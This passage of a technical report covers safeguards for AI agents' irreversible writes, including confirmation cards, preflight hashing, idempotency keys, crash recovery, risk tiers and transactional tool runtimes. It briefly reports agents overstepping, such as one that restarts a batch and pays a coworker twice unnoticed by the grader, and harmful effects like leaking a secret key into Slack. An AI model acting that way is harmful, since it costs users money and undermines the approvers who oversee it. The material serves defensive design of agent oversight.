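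The approval step can cause a duplicate write. In *Agent Idempotency Is an Orchestration Contract, Not a Tool Property*, Pan describes runtimes that repeat a tool call when they resume after an approval, or when a person clicks "approve" twice. Pan recommends deciding in advance, for each tool, whether the runtime should return the saved result or reject the second call with an explanation. The runtime should issue a new key only when a person explicitly requests a second execution.

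### Recovery after a crash

After a restart, the gateway has only its saved record to go by.

| When the gateway crashed | What the record shows | What the gateway does |
|---|---|---|
| After the approval | Approved | Repeats the preflight and sends the write if the digest matches |
| Just before or after sending | Dispatched, without a result | Resends with the same key, or reads back if the service accepts no key |
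| After the reply arrived but before saving it | Dispatched, without a result | The same, and the service returns the original result |
| After saving the result | Confirmed | Returns the saved receipt |

The gateway should never act on an old approval alone. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) requires a restarted system to query the service again and compare the current state with the saved permission before continuing.

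*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, makes a similar distinction between crashes. If the runtime can show that it never began sending a prepared write, it may release the approval. If sending may have begun, the approval stays used and the outcome stays unknown. He and Yu add that even a record that the write hasn't been sent isn't final, because another process may be about to send it. They identified five such crash windows from their code but did not run crash tests.

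Xu did run such tests, with 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. The full runtime combined permission checks, a durable record, keys and a query to the target after a crash. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an effect, while each simpler runtime did so in 117. When Xu removed only the query, the runtime still produced no duplicates, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials in which it crashed after the effect, whereas with the query it always could. A key can therefore keep the shop from paying $360 and still leave the agent unable to confirm the $180 payment. The trials reused 24 constructed cases and a target that Xu controlled, so even this many trials are weak evidence of how other services would behave.

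If recovery can't establish whether a write took effect, someone has to decide whether to risk retrying it. In an experiment in *Nexus* (2026), the agent's process stopped just after an outside service had committed the third of six steps. One setup paused there, and the service recorded no further effect until the caller explicitly chose to retry, at least 30 seconds later. According to *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), if an operator retries all k writes that were in progress at the crash, at most k effects can happen twice.

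A crash halfway through a batch combines these cases. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 had to pay eight coworkers $200 each. The first payment, to Alex, went through but returned a server error. In one run, the agent checked its payments and paid only the other seven. In another, it started over, so Alex received $400. The task's automatic grader missed the duplicate because it checked only who had been paid and whether each payment was $200.

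One approval can cover all eight payments, but each payment needs its own key and state. Suppose the account starts with $2,000, and the gateway crashes after three confirmed payments and a fourth with an unknown outcome. The approved preflight started from $2,000 and ended at $400. The balance is now $1,400 or $1,200, so the original digest can't match. The gateway first resends the fourth payment with the same key, which brings the balance to $1,200 either way. It then runs a preflight for the four payments it hasn't sent. If that preflight also ends at $400, the rest of the batch still matches what the approver accepted. If it ends at any other figure, another transaction has changed the account, and the remaining payments need a new approval.

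When the whole batch is one request with one key, the gateway can safely resend it only if the service resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, which is the condition in Li's proof.

### The execution receipt

The execution receipt documents what ran, whereas the approver's signature proves only that someone agreed to it. In the UT Austin lecture, the receipt combines facts from before, during and after the write. For the refund, it would contain:

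- the hashes of the intent and the original state, the predicted change from $400 to $220, and a way to reverse it
- the manager's identity, the approval's nonce, the conditions checked again at execution, and the credential used
- the service's refund number, the observed balance of $220, and the checks and notifications that followed

It should also list each attempt and show whether a reply, a retry or a read-back confirmed the result. A person investigating a complaint can then see that two requests produced one refund.

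Later steps, including the email that tells the customer about the refund, should wait for the receipt. EffectMatch enforces this by releasing dependent work only after it has saved a confirmation. Zhang and colleagues stopped the process between saving the result and saving the confirmation in 90 runs. The result was correct every time, but the system held back the next step in all 90, because the processes started afterward could read confirmations but not reconstruct missing ones. Xu's full runtime also did not complete a write without saved evidence. When Xu made the evidence storage fail, 75 of 100 writes stayed unresolved. A gateway can avoid much of this delay by resending the write with the same key to get the original result, then saving the receipt.

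### What returns when one safeguard is missing

Without confirmation, the agent can refund the wrong customer even if the refund runs only once and has exactly the predicted impact. In a test by He and Yu, a gateway with a deliberately permissive policy authorized a harmful action even though every technical check worked. Xu's runtime carried out all 100 writes that lacked valid authority when it had no permission check, while the versions with a check blocked them all.

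Without the impact digest or an equivalent version check, nothing detects the $200 refund that the colleague issues while the manager is deciding, and the customer receives $380 for one lamp. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test by switching off EffectMatch's comparison of actual and approved changes. With the comparison on, the system rejected all 27 database changes and all 117 business changes that the researchers had made faulty, and with it off, the system saved them all.

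Without the key, a resend after the lost reply can pay the customer $360. The second preflight would detect the changed balance, but it would only prompt the manager to approve the duplicate. A system can also lose this protection if one of its interfaces doesn't require the key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined ACP, a protocol for purchases by agents. ACP's ordinary web interface requires a key for changes to a checkout, but its interface for agent tools accepts a completed purchase without one. The paper's corrected version of the protocol makes the key mandatory and saves it with the caller, the request's fingerprint and the response.

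### Published systems

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, combines all three safeguards. A risky write can wait as a draft for review, and the request to execute it is tied to the impact summary that the reviewer saw, which the specification calls "preflight hashing". If a high-risk write arrives for automatic execution without an idempotency key, the server must turn it into a draft. If a key has already led to an execution, the server must not repeat the effects. The specification only recommends returning the earlier outcome, so a compliant server could prevent a second refund without telling the agent the outcome of the first.

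Pan and Hou describe a production system with previews, approvals and idempotency keys. Only 25 of its 85 tools support previews, and the protocol lets an agent skip them. The system saves the approved arguments, but the published procedure doesn't repeat the preview between approval and execution, so it wouldn't detect the colleague's refund. In a test of 50 tasks, the success rate rose from 64% with ordinary interfaces to 88% with the new ones. The new interfaces also had better search and error messages, so the gain can't be credited to the safeguards.

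EffectMatch has the broadest tests of these systems. It ties each approval to one execution and the current state, compares the effects, and attaches idempotency keys to web requests. But the application supplies the approval, so the tests don't show whether a person would have noticed a bad refund. The experiments also didn't remove the keys separately to measure their contribution. He and Yu tested single-use approvals, concurrent requests and a lost reply, but used only a mock service and scripted approvals.

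*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) turns similar requirements into a test of an agent's log. Every destructive call must follow a proposal that the user confirmed, the agent must not repeat a write if the repeat would have a second effect, and it must read the relevant state before each write. The test can measure a model's behavior but doesn't stop a bad write, and reading the state is a weaker check than comparing it with what someone approved.

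No published experiment appears to test the complete path, in which people approve writes, the data change while they decide, and replies get lost. Pan suggests running a scripted agent against an unreliable service and counting how many times each user request takes effect, which should always be once. That count would catch the $360 refund. The test should also count approval cards, because if the gateway sends the manager two cards for one refund and the manager refuses the second, the refund still takes effect only once.

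## Which writes to guard and what the safeguards cost

The complete write path is more work than many writes justify. A $180 refund may warrant an approval card, two preflights and an idempotency key, but an agent that moves calendar entries all day would show its user far too many cards if every change went through the same steps. A company therefore has to sort its writes and decide which safeguards each kind gets.

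### Sorting writes by risk

Five properties account for most of the difference in risk between one write and another.

| Property | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Archiving an email | Sending an email |
| Scope | Changing one customer's record | Changing every customer's record |
| Amount | A $20 refund | A $5,000 payment |
| Recipient | The plumber the company pays every month | An account it has never paid |
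| Audience | A note to one colleague | A post on the company's public page |

The tool call usually contains the amount and the recipient, but the scope may not be clear until a preflight is run, as with the call to delete all inactive accounts. A single high-risk property can be enough reason to hold a write. Even a $20 payment to an unknown account is worth checking, because the account no longer counts as new after the payment goes through.

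AWS sorts agent actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent carries them out on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk; the agent still carries them out, but an operator is notified. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and require a person's approval first. Notification helps only if the operator can still do something about the write, so it works better for a settings change than for a sent email.

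Applied literally, this scheme requires approval too often. Even a one-line reply to a colleague would need it, because the reply is irreversible. AWS's security guidance is stricter still about small writes. It lets only read-only operations run without approval and requires one reviewer for low-risk writes. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, for example from several reviewers or through a separate channel. An agent that makes 200 small edits a day would generate 200 approval requests under this guidance, which also warns that reviewing everything leads to rubber-stamp approvals. Reversibility is a good first criterion, but a company also has to consider how much harm a mistake would do.

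### Undeclared tools and tool labels

A gateway can sort writes only if it has a description of what each tool does. In ASU, the gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, a tool's declaration gives its class, such as read, delete, send or pay, and a closed list of arguments with their types. The gateway denies a call that contains an unlisted argument. Every call to a tool without a declaration goes to the approver, with a warning on the card. If these calls skipped approval by default, the tools the company knows least about would get the least scrutiny.

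Many tools come with labels from their authors. Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, has let a tool's author mark it as read-only, destructive, idempotent or "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside systems. A blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes all these labels as hints. The defaults are cautious, so an unlabeled tool counts as destructive, unsafe to repeat, open to the outside world and not read-only.

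The labels are only hints because whoever runs the tool's server writes them, and the protocol doesn't check them against the tool's behavior. A server operator could maliciously mark a deletion as read-only or carelessly forget that an update also sends a notification. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* page warns that programs should never base decisions about tool use on labels from untrusted servers.

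Even an accurate label can be too coarse. A tool that runs any database command has one label, whether it is listing customers or deleting them. The "idempotent" label also gives weaker protection than an idempotency key. It means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect, but a late retry could still undo a change a colleague made in the meantime.

A gateway can still let a "destructive" label from an unknown server raise a write to a higher tier, because a false label would only cause an unnecessary confirmation card. It should let a "read-only" label lower the tier only if the company trusts the server or has checked the tool itself.

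### Triggers and running totals

The risk of using a tool varies from call to call, even though the tool's class is fixed. AWS therefore recommends combining fixed properties with signals about the particular request, such as how often the agent has made similar requests, the time of day and recent anomalies.

ASU's policy requires confirmation when any recipient in the call is new, when the amount is over a threshold, when the tool is destructive, or when the agent starts the call without a request from the user. Kodathala and colleagues don't count the last check as a defense, because the gateway has only the agent's own report of how a call began.

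Thresholds that apply to each write separately miss harm that builds up from small writes. Suppose payments over $100 need approval, and an agent stuck in a loop issues refunds of $45, each too small to need it. ASU's default limit of five writes or $200 in 600 seconds applies to the refunds as a group, so the fifth, which brings the total to $225, triggers a card.

With only a ten-minute window, an agent can pay out $200 every ten minutes without exceeding the limit, which adds up to $1,200 an hour, or $9,600 during an eight-hour night. A policy therefore needs a daily limit as well. The limit of five writes, on the other hand, interrupts ordinary bulk work such as sending thirty invitations. The agent can avoid this by submitting the whole list as one write, so that the approver sees all thirty recipients on one card.

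Developers can easily assume that another part of the system keeps the running total of payments. Kodathala and colleagues tested the reference software for Google's Agent Payments Protocol and found that a budget limits the total only if the developer stores earlier payments and adds them up. Otherwise, two payments that are each within the budget can together exceed it.

### A rule for when to ask

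Comparing the costs can suggest where to set a threshold. The rule below is illustrative, and so are its numbers. Ask for confirmation when

p × q × L > C + (1 − p) × f × D

Here p is the chance that the write is wrong, q is the chance that the approver catches a wrong write, and L is the loss if a wrong write goes through. C is the cost of asking, f is the chance that the approver refuses a correct write, and D is the cost of such a refusal. The left side is the average loss that asking prevents, and the right side is the total cost of asking.

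Suppose that 2 in 1,000 writes are wrong and the approver catches 70% of them. Asking costs $1, about a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour. The approver also refuses 2% of correct writes, at a cost of $10 each. The total cost of asking is then

1 + 0.998 × 0.02 × 10 ≈ $1.20

Asking for confirmation is worth it when a wrong write would lose more than about $860. At a loss of $5,000, asking saves 0.002 × 0.7 × 5,000 = $7 on average, which is more than it costs. At a loss of $50, it saves only 7 cents.

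A lower catch rate raises that threshold. The table keeps the other values fixed and uses catch rates from the studies of human approvers.

| Who approves | Catch rate | Asking pays above a loss of |
|---|---|---|
| The approver in the example | 70% | $860 |
| Yan's participants, who approved every action | 59.6% | $1,010 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | $4,400 |
| The same testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | $12,000 |

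At the testers' average catch rate, confirming the $5,000 write saves $1.36, slightly more than the confirmation costs. After 50 prompts, it saves 50 cents, which is less than it costs.

Unnecessary cards therefore take up approvers' time and also weaken their review of other writes. If a gateway also requires cards for a hundred $50 payments, reviewing them costs about $120 and saves $7. If those hundred cards then lower the catch rate from 70% to 5%, the protection on the next $5,000 payment falls from $7 to $0.50. Because the rule treats each write separately, a company that uses it should check that its approvers can read the resulting number of cards.

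An automated reviewer can check many writes that would never justify a person's time, leaving people to review those where a mistake would be expensive. Suppose a check costs one cent and the reviewer catches 83% of wrong writes and refuses 0.4% of correct ones, the rates Anthropic reported for auto mode on two different sets of coding actions. A check is then worthwhile when a wrong write would cause a loss of more than about $30.

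p is the hardest value to estimate because the published rates of overreach come from tasks designed to provoke it. If 2% of writes were wrong instead of 0.2%, the $860 threshold would fall to about $85. A company can improve its estimate by counting, for each tool, the writes it later has to correct.

An average is also a poor guide to a loss that the company might not survive. Thousands of saved minutes don't make up for permanently losing a production database, so a write that could destroy one needs approval regardless of the formula's result.

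### What the safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Cost of each write | Work to build it | Typical false alarm or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A person's attention, and a wait of seconds to hours | A gateway, an accurate card and an approval channel | The approver refuses a correct write |
| Preflight hashing | Two extra computations or dry runs | A separate preflight for every kind of write | A harmless change stops the write |
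| Idempotency key | One stored record | Support in the service, and a saved key in the runtime | A reused key suppresses a second, intended write |

Confirmation slows tasks mainly because the agent has to wait for approval. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the delay in *Cordon*, using 45 multi-step tasks and a runtime that holds back risky effects. When the test policy approved every request, the average task took 31.35 seconds with the runtime and 25.55 without it, an increase of 22.7%. Excluding the waits for approval, tasks ran about a quarter faster with the runtime than without it, partly because the agent called the model less often. Each approval therefore added about twelve seconds. These approvals came from a fixed policy, and a busy manager would take far longer to respond.

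Preflight hashing takes the most engineering but usually little human time. A developer has to find out what each tool can change, decide which fields belong in the record, and keep the preflight up to date as the service evolves. If a digest goes stale during a long wait, the approver also has to read a second card. The full method is worth building for a few tools whose effects are large and don't appear in the call, such as bulk deletions. For a change to a single object, a version check gives much of the protection for far less work.

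Idempotency keys add the least overhead. If a service stores one kilobyte for each key, a million writes a day kept for 30 days take up about 30 gigabytes. The harder requirement is that the service must support keys. Mansoor and colleagues note that without this support, checking before a retry is only a best effort, because two overlapping attempts can still both take effect.

Idempotency keys suit nearly every write because they take nobody's attention, so frequent use doesn't make them less effective. The main exceptions are writes that are already safe to repeat and can't overwrite someone else's change. Keys are worthwhile even when duplicates are rare and fairly inexpensive. If 2 in 1,000 writes would otherwise happen twice, a duplicate costs $50, and keys prevent 86% of duplicates, roughly the reduction in Li's experiment, then a key saves an average of about nine cents per write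 and costs a small fraction of a cent. In one episode that Li reproduces, an agent gave a Mastodon post a key made from the product's name and version, which made it safe to resend the post without checking anything.

Confirmation suits only a few writes because each card uses up attention that a later card may need.

### Undo, delays and narrower credentials

Confirmation is meant to catch a mistake before the write, while undo repairs it afterward. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than a proposed action, especially when the action is code. Their runtime pairs each action with one that reverses it. A developer can list these pairs in advance, or a language model can propose the reverse action, in which case the runtime records whether it worked. The researchers accept that the model may get a reversal wrong the first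 time, which makes this option a poor fit for a production database.

GoEX can undo database writes in two ways. It can hold a transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees a clean rollback but makes other users wait. It can also commit at once and run a reverse command later, which is faster but less certain. For files, it relies on Git's saved versions. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that keeping old versions takes storage and computing time. GoEX has a working implementation but no measurements, so it doesn't show how often an undo would succeed.

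Undo reduces the loss L in the rule for asking, provided that someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong deletion would cost $5,000, the company notices 80% of such mistakes before the backup expires, and restoring the data costs $20. The average loss is then

0.2 × 5,000 + 0.8 × 20 = $1,016

Confirming the deletion costs $1.20 and now saves only $1.42, down from $7. A reliable undo can therefore make confirmation unnecessary.

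If a write has no exact undo, a second write may offset it. This is called compensation. An agent that has booked the wrong hotel can cancel the room, perhaps for a fee, but no second write can offset a sent email.

A delay makes an irreversible write reversible for a limited time. Railway, for example, now delays deletions by 48 hours. If nobody responds, a write that needs approval stays blocked, but a delayed write goes ahead when the time runs out. A delay is therefore useful only if someone looks at the pending writes. It also makes every correct write late, and a two-day wait is acceptable for deleting a storage volume but not for telling a customer that the plumber is on the way.

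Narrower credentials make some writes impossible for the agent. An agent that can read email but not send it needs no confirmation card for outgoing messages. GoEX chooses credentials by looking for a service's name in the user's request, so a request to send a Slack message makes only the Slack key available. This method is crude, since a request that mentions a service for another reason would also unlock its key. At PocketOS, a token limited to the staging environment would have prevented the deletion of a production volume, because it couldn't have authorized that action.

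Giving an agent its user's permissions is a weaker limit. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientific computing platform where the agent runs under the user's account and submits jobs with the user's token. The agent has no privileges that the user lacks, and the records show whose agent submitted each job. But it can do anything the user can, including deleting the user's results, so the platform also has approval controls for actions that change something.

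### Transactional tool use

Two research systems from 2026 extend database transactions to tool calls by delaying irreversible effects until the rest of the task has succeeded.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately because the agent can cancel them, possibly for a fee. Atomix holds the email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email. It sends the email once everything has succeeded and all earlier work on the same bookings has finished.

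The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a later step failed or the agent had used outdated data.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring a saved state and running the steps again | 200 |
| Atomix, with the email tool in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid email, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Atomix relies heavily on tools being classified correctly. It sent 60% of the invalid emails when email wasn't classified as irreversible, so an MCP label from an untrusted server would be a poor basis for classifying tools.

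Atomix stood out less in ordinary recovery. In simulated customer-service tasks for an online shop, each tool call was set to fail with a probability of 30%. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind, and restoring a saved state completed 16. The other methods completed at most 7% of tasks this way.

Cordon decides on the whole task at once, after checking how its steps fit together. Until then, the agent's file changes stay in a private copy and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message. Reading logs and posting to Slack are both routine, but together they could expose the key. A confirmation card for the Slack message alone wouldn't show where the text came from.

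An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45 test tasks. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon with nine existing kinds of defense, each on five of the tasks. The existing defenses stopped 14 harmful effects in time, detected five too late and missed 26, while Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the tasks around the faults that Cordon looks for, and they did not test the existing defenses in combination, so the gap would probably be smaller elsewhere. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Undoing the local changes of a failed step took a median of 4.17 milliseconds.

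Cordon and Atomix protect only the calls that pass through them. If Cordon can't track a tool's effects, it either rejects the tool or records that the effects are outside its control. Neither system can release two emails as a single unit. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report the partial result. Holding effects back also limits what an agent can do in one task, because a customer can't answer an email that is still in the outbox.

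Transactions therefore work alongside the three safeguards. Atomix and Cordon both use idempotency keys when they release an effect. Atomix doesn't check whether the user wanted the write, but a developer can add a check that does. Cordon can hold a write for approval. A held write is also well suited to an approval card, because the other steps have finished by then and the approver can see their results.

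### When nobody can approve

An agent that works overnight may wait hours for an answer, and the usual fallback is to block the write. Blocking isn't free, because it also stops the correct writes. If the gateway blocks everything in a category, it catches every wrong write (q = 1) and refuses every correct one (f = 1). With no approver to pay for, the rule becomes

p × L > (1 − p) × D

With p = 0.002, blocking is worthwhile when the possible loss is more than 499 times the cost of delaying a correct write. If a night's delay costs $10, the gateway should hold writes that could lose more than about $5,000. If the delay costs $1, that threshold drops to about $500. A payment due at midnight costs more to delay than one due next week, so the fallback should depend on the write.

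For the remaining writes, the gateway can compare how long a write can be undone with how long it will be until someone checks it. A deletion with a 48-hour delay can start at 2 a.m. because an employee who arrives at 9 can still cancel it, but a 30-second window for recalling an email would close long before then. The same comparison applies to notifications, since an operator who reads one in the morning can still correct a setting but can't retrieve a payment.

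A person can also make some of the decisions before leaving the agent to run unattended. For example, they might issue a standing grant for that night's refunds, limited to listed customers, $50 each and $1,000 in total, and give the agent a credential that works only for the refund service. Once the agent reaches a limit, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the held writes. The gateway should use its own schedule, not information from the agent, to determine whether a run is unattended.

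The held writes need a fresh preflight in the morning. If thirty of them are similar, the gateway can show them on one card with every recipient and the total, because thirty separate cards would recreate the problem that sorting was meant to avoid. The company needs someone on call for the few writes that can neither wait nor be undone, such as a change to a failing production server.
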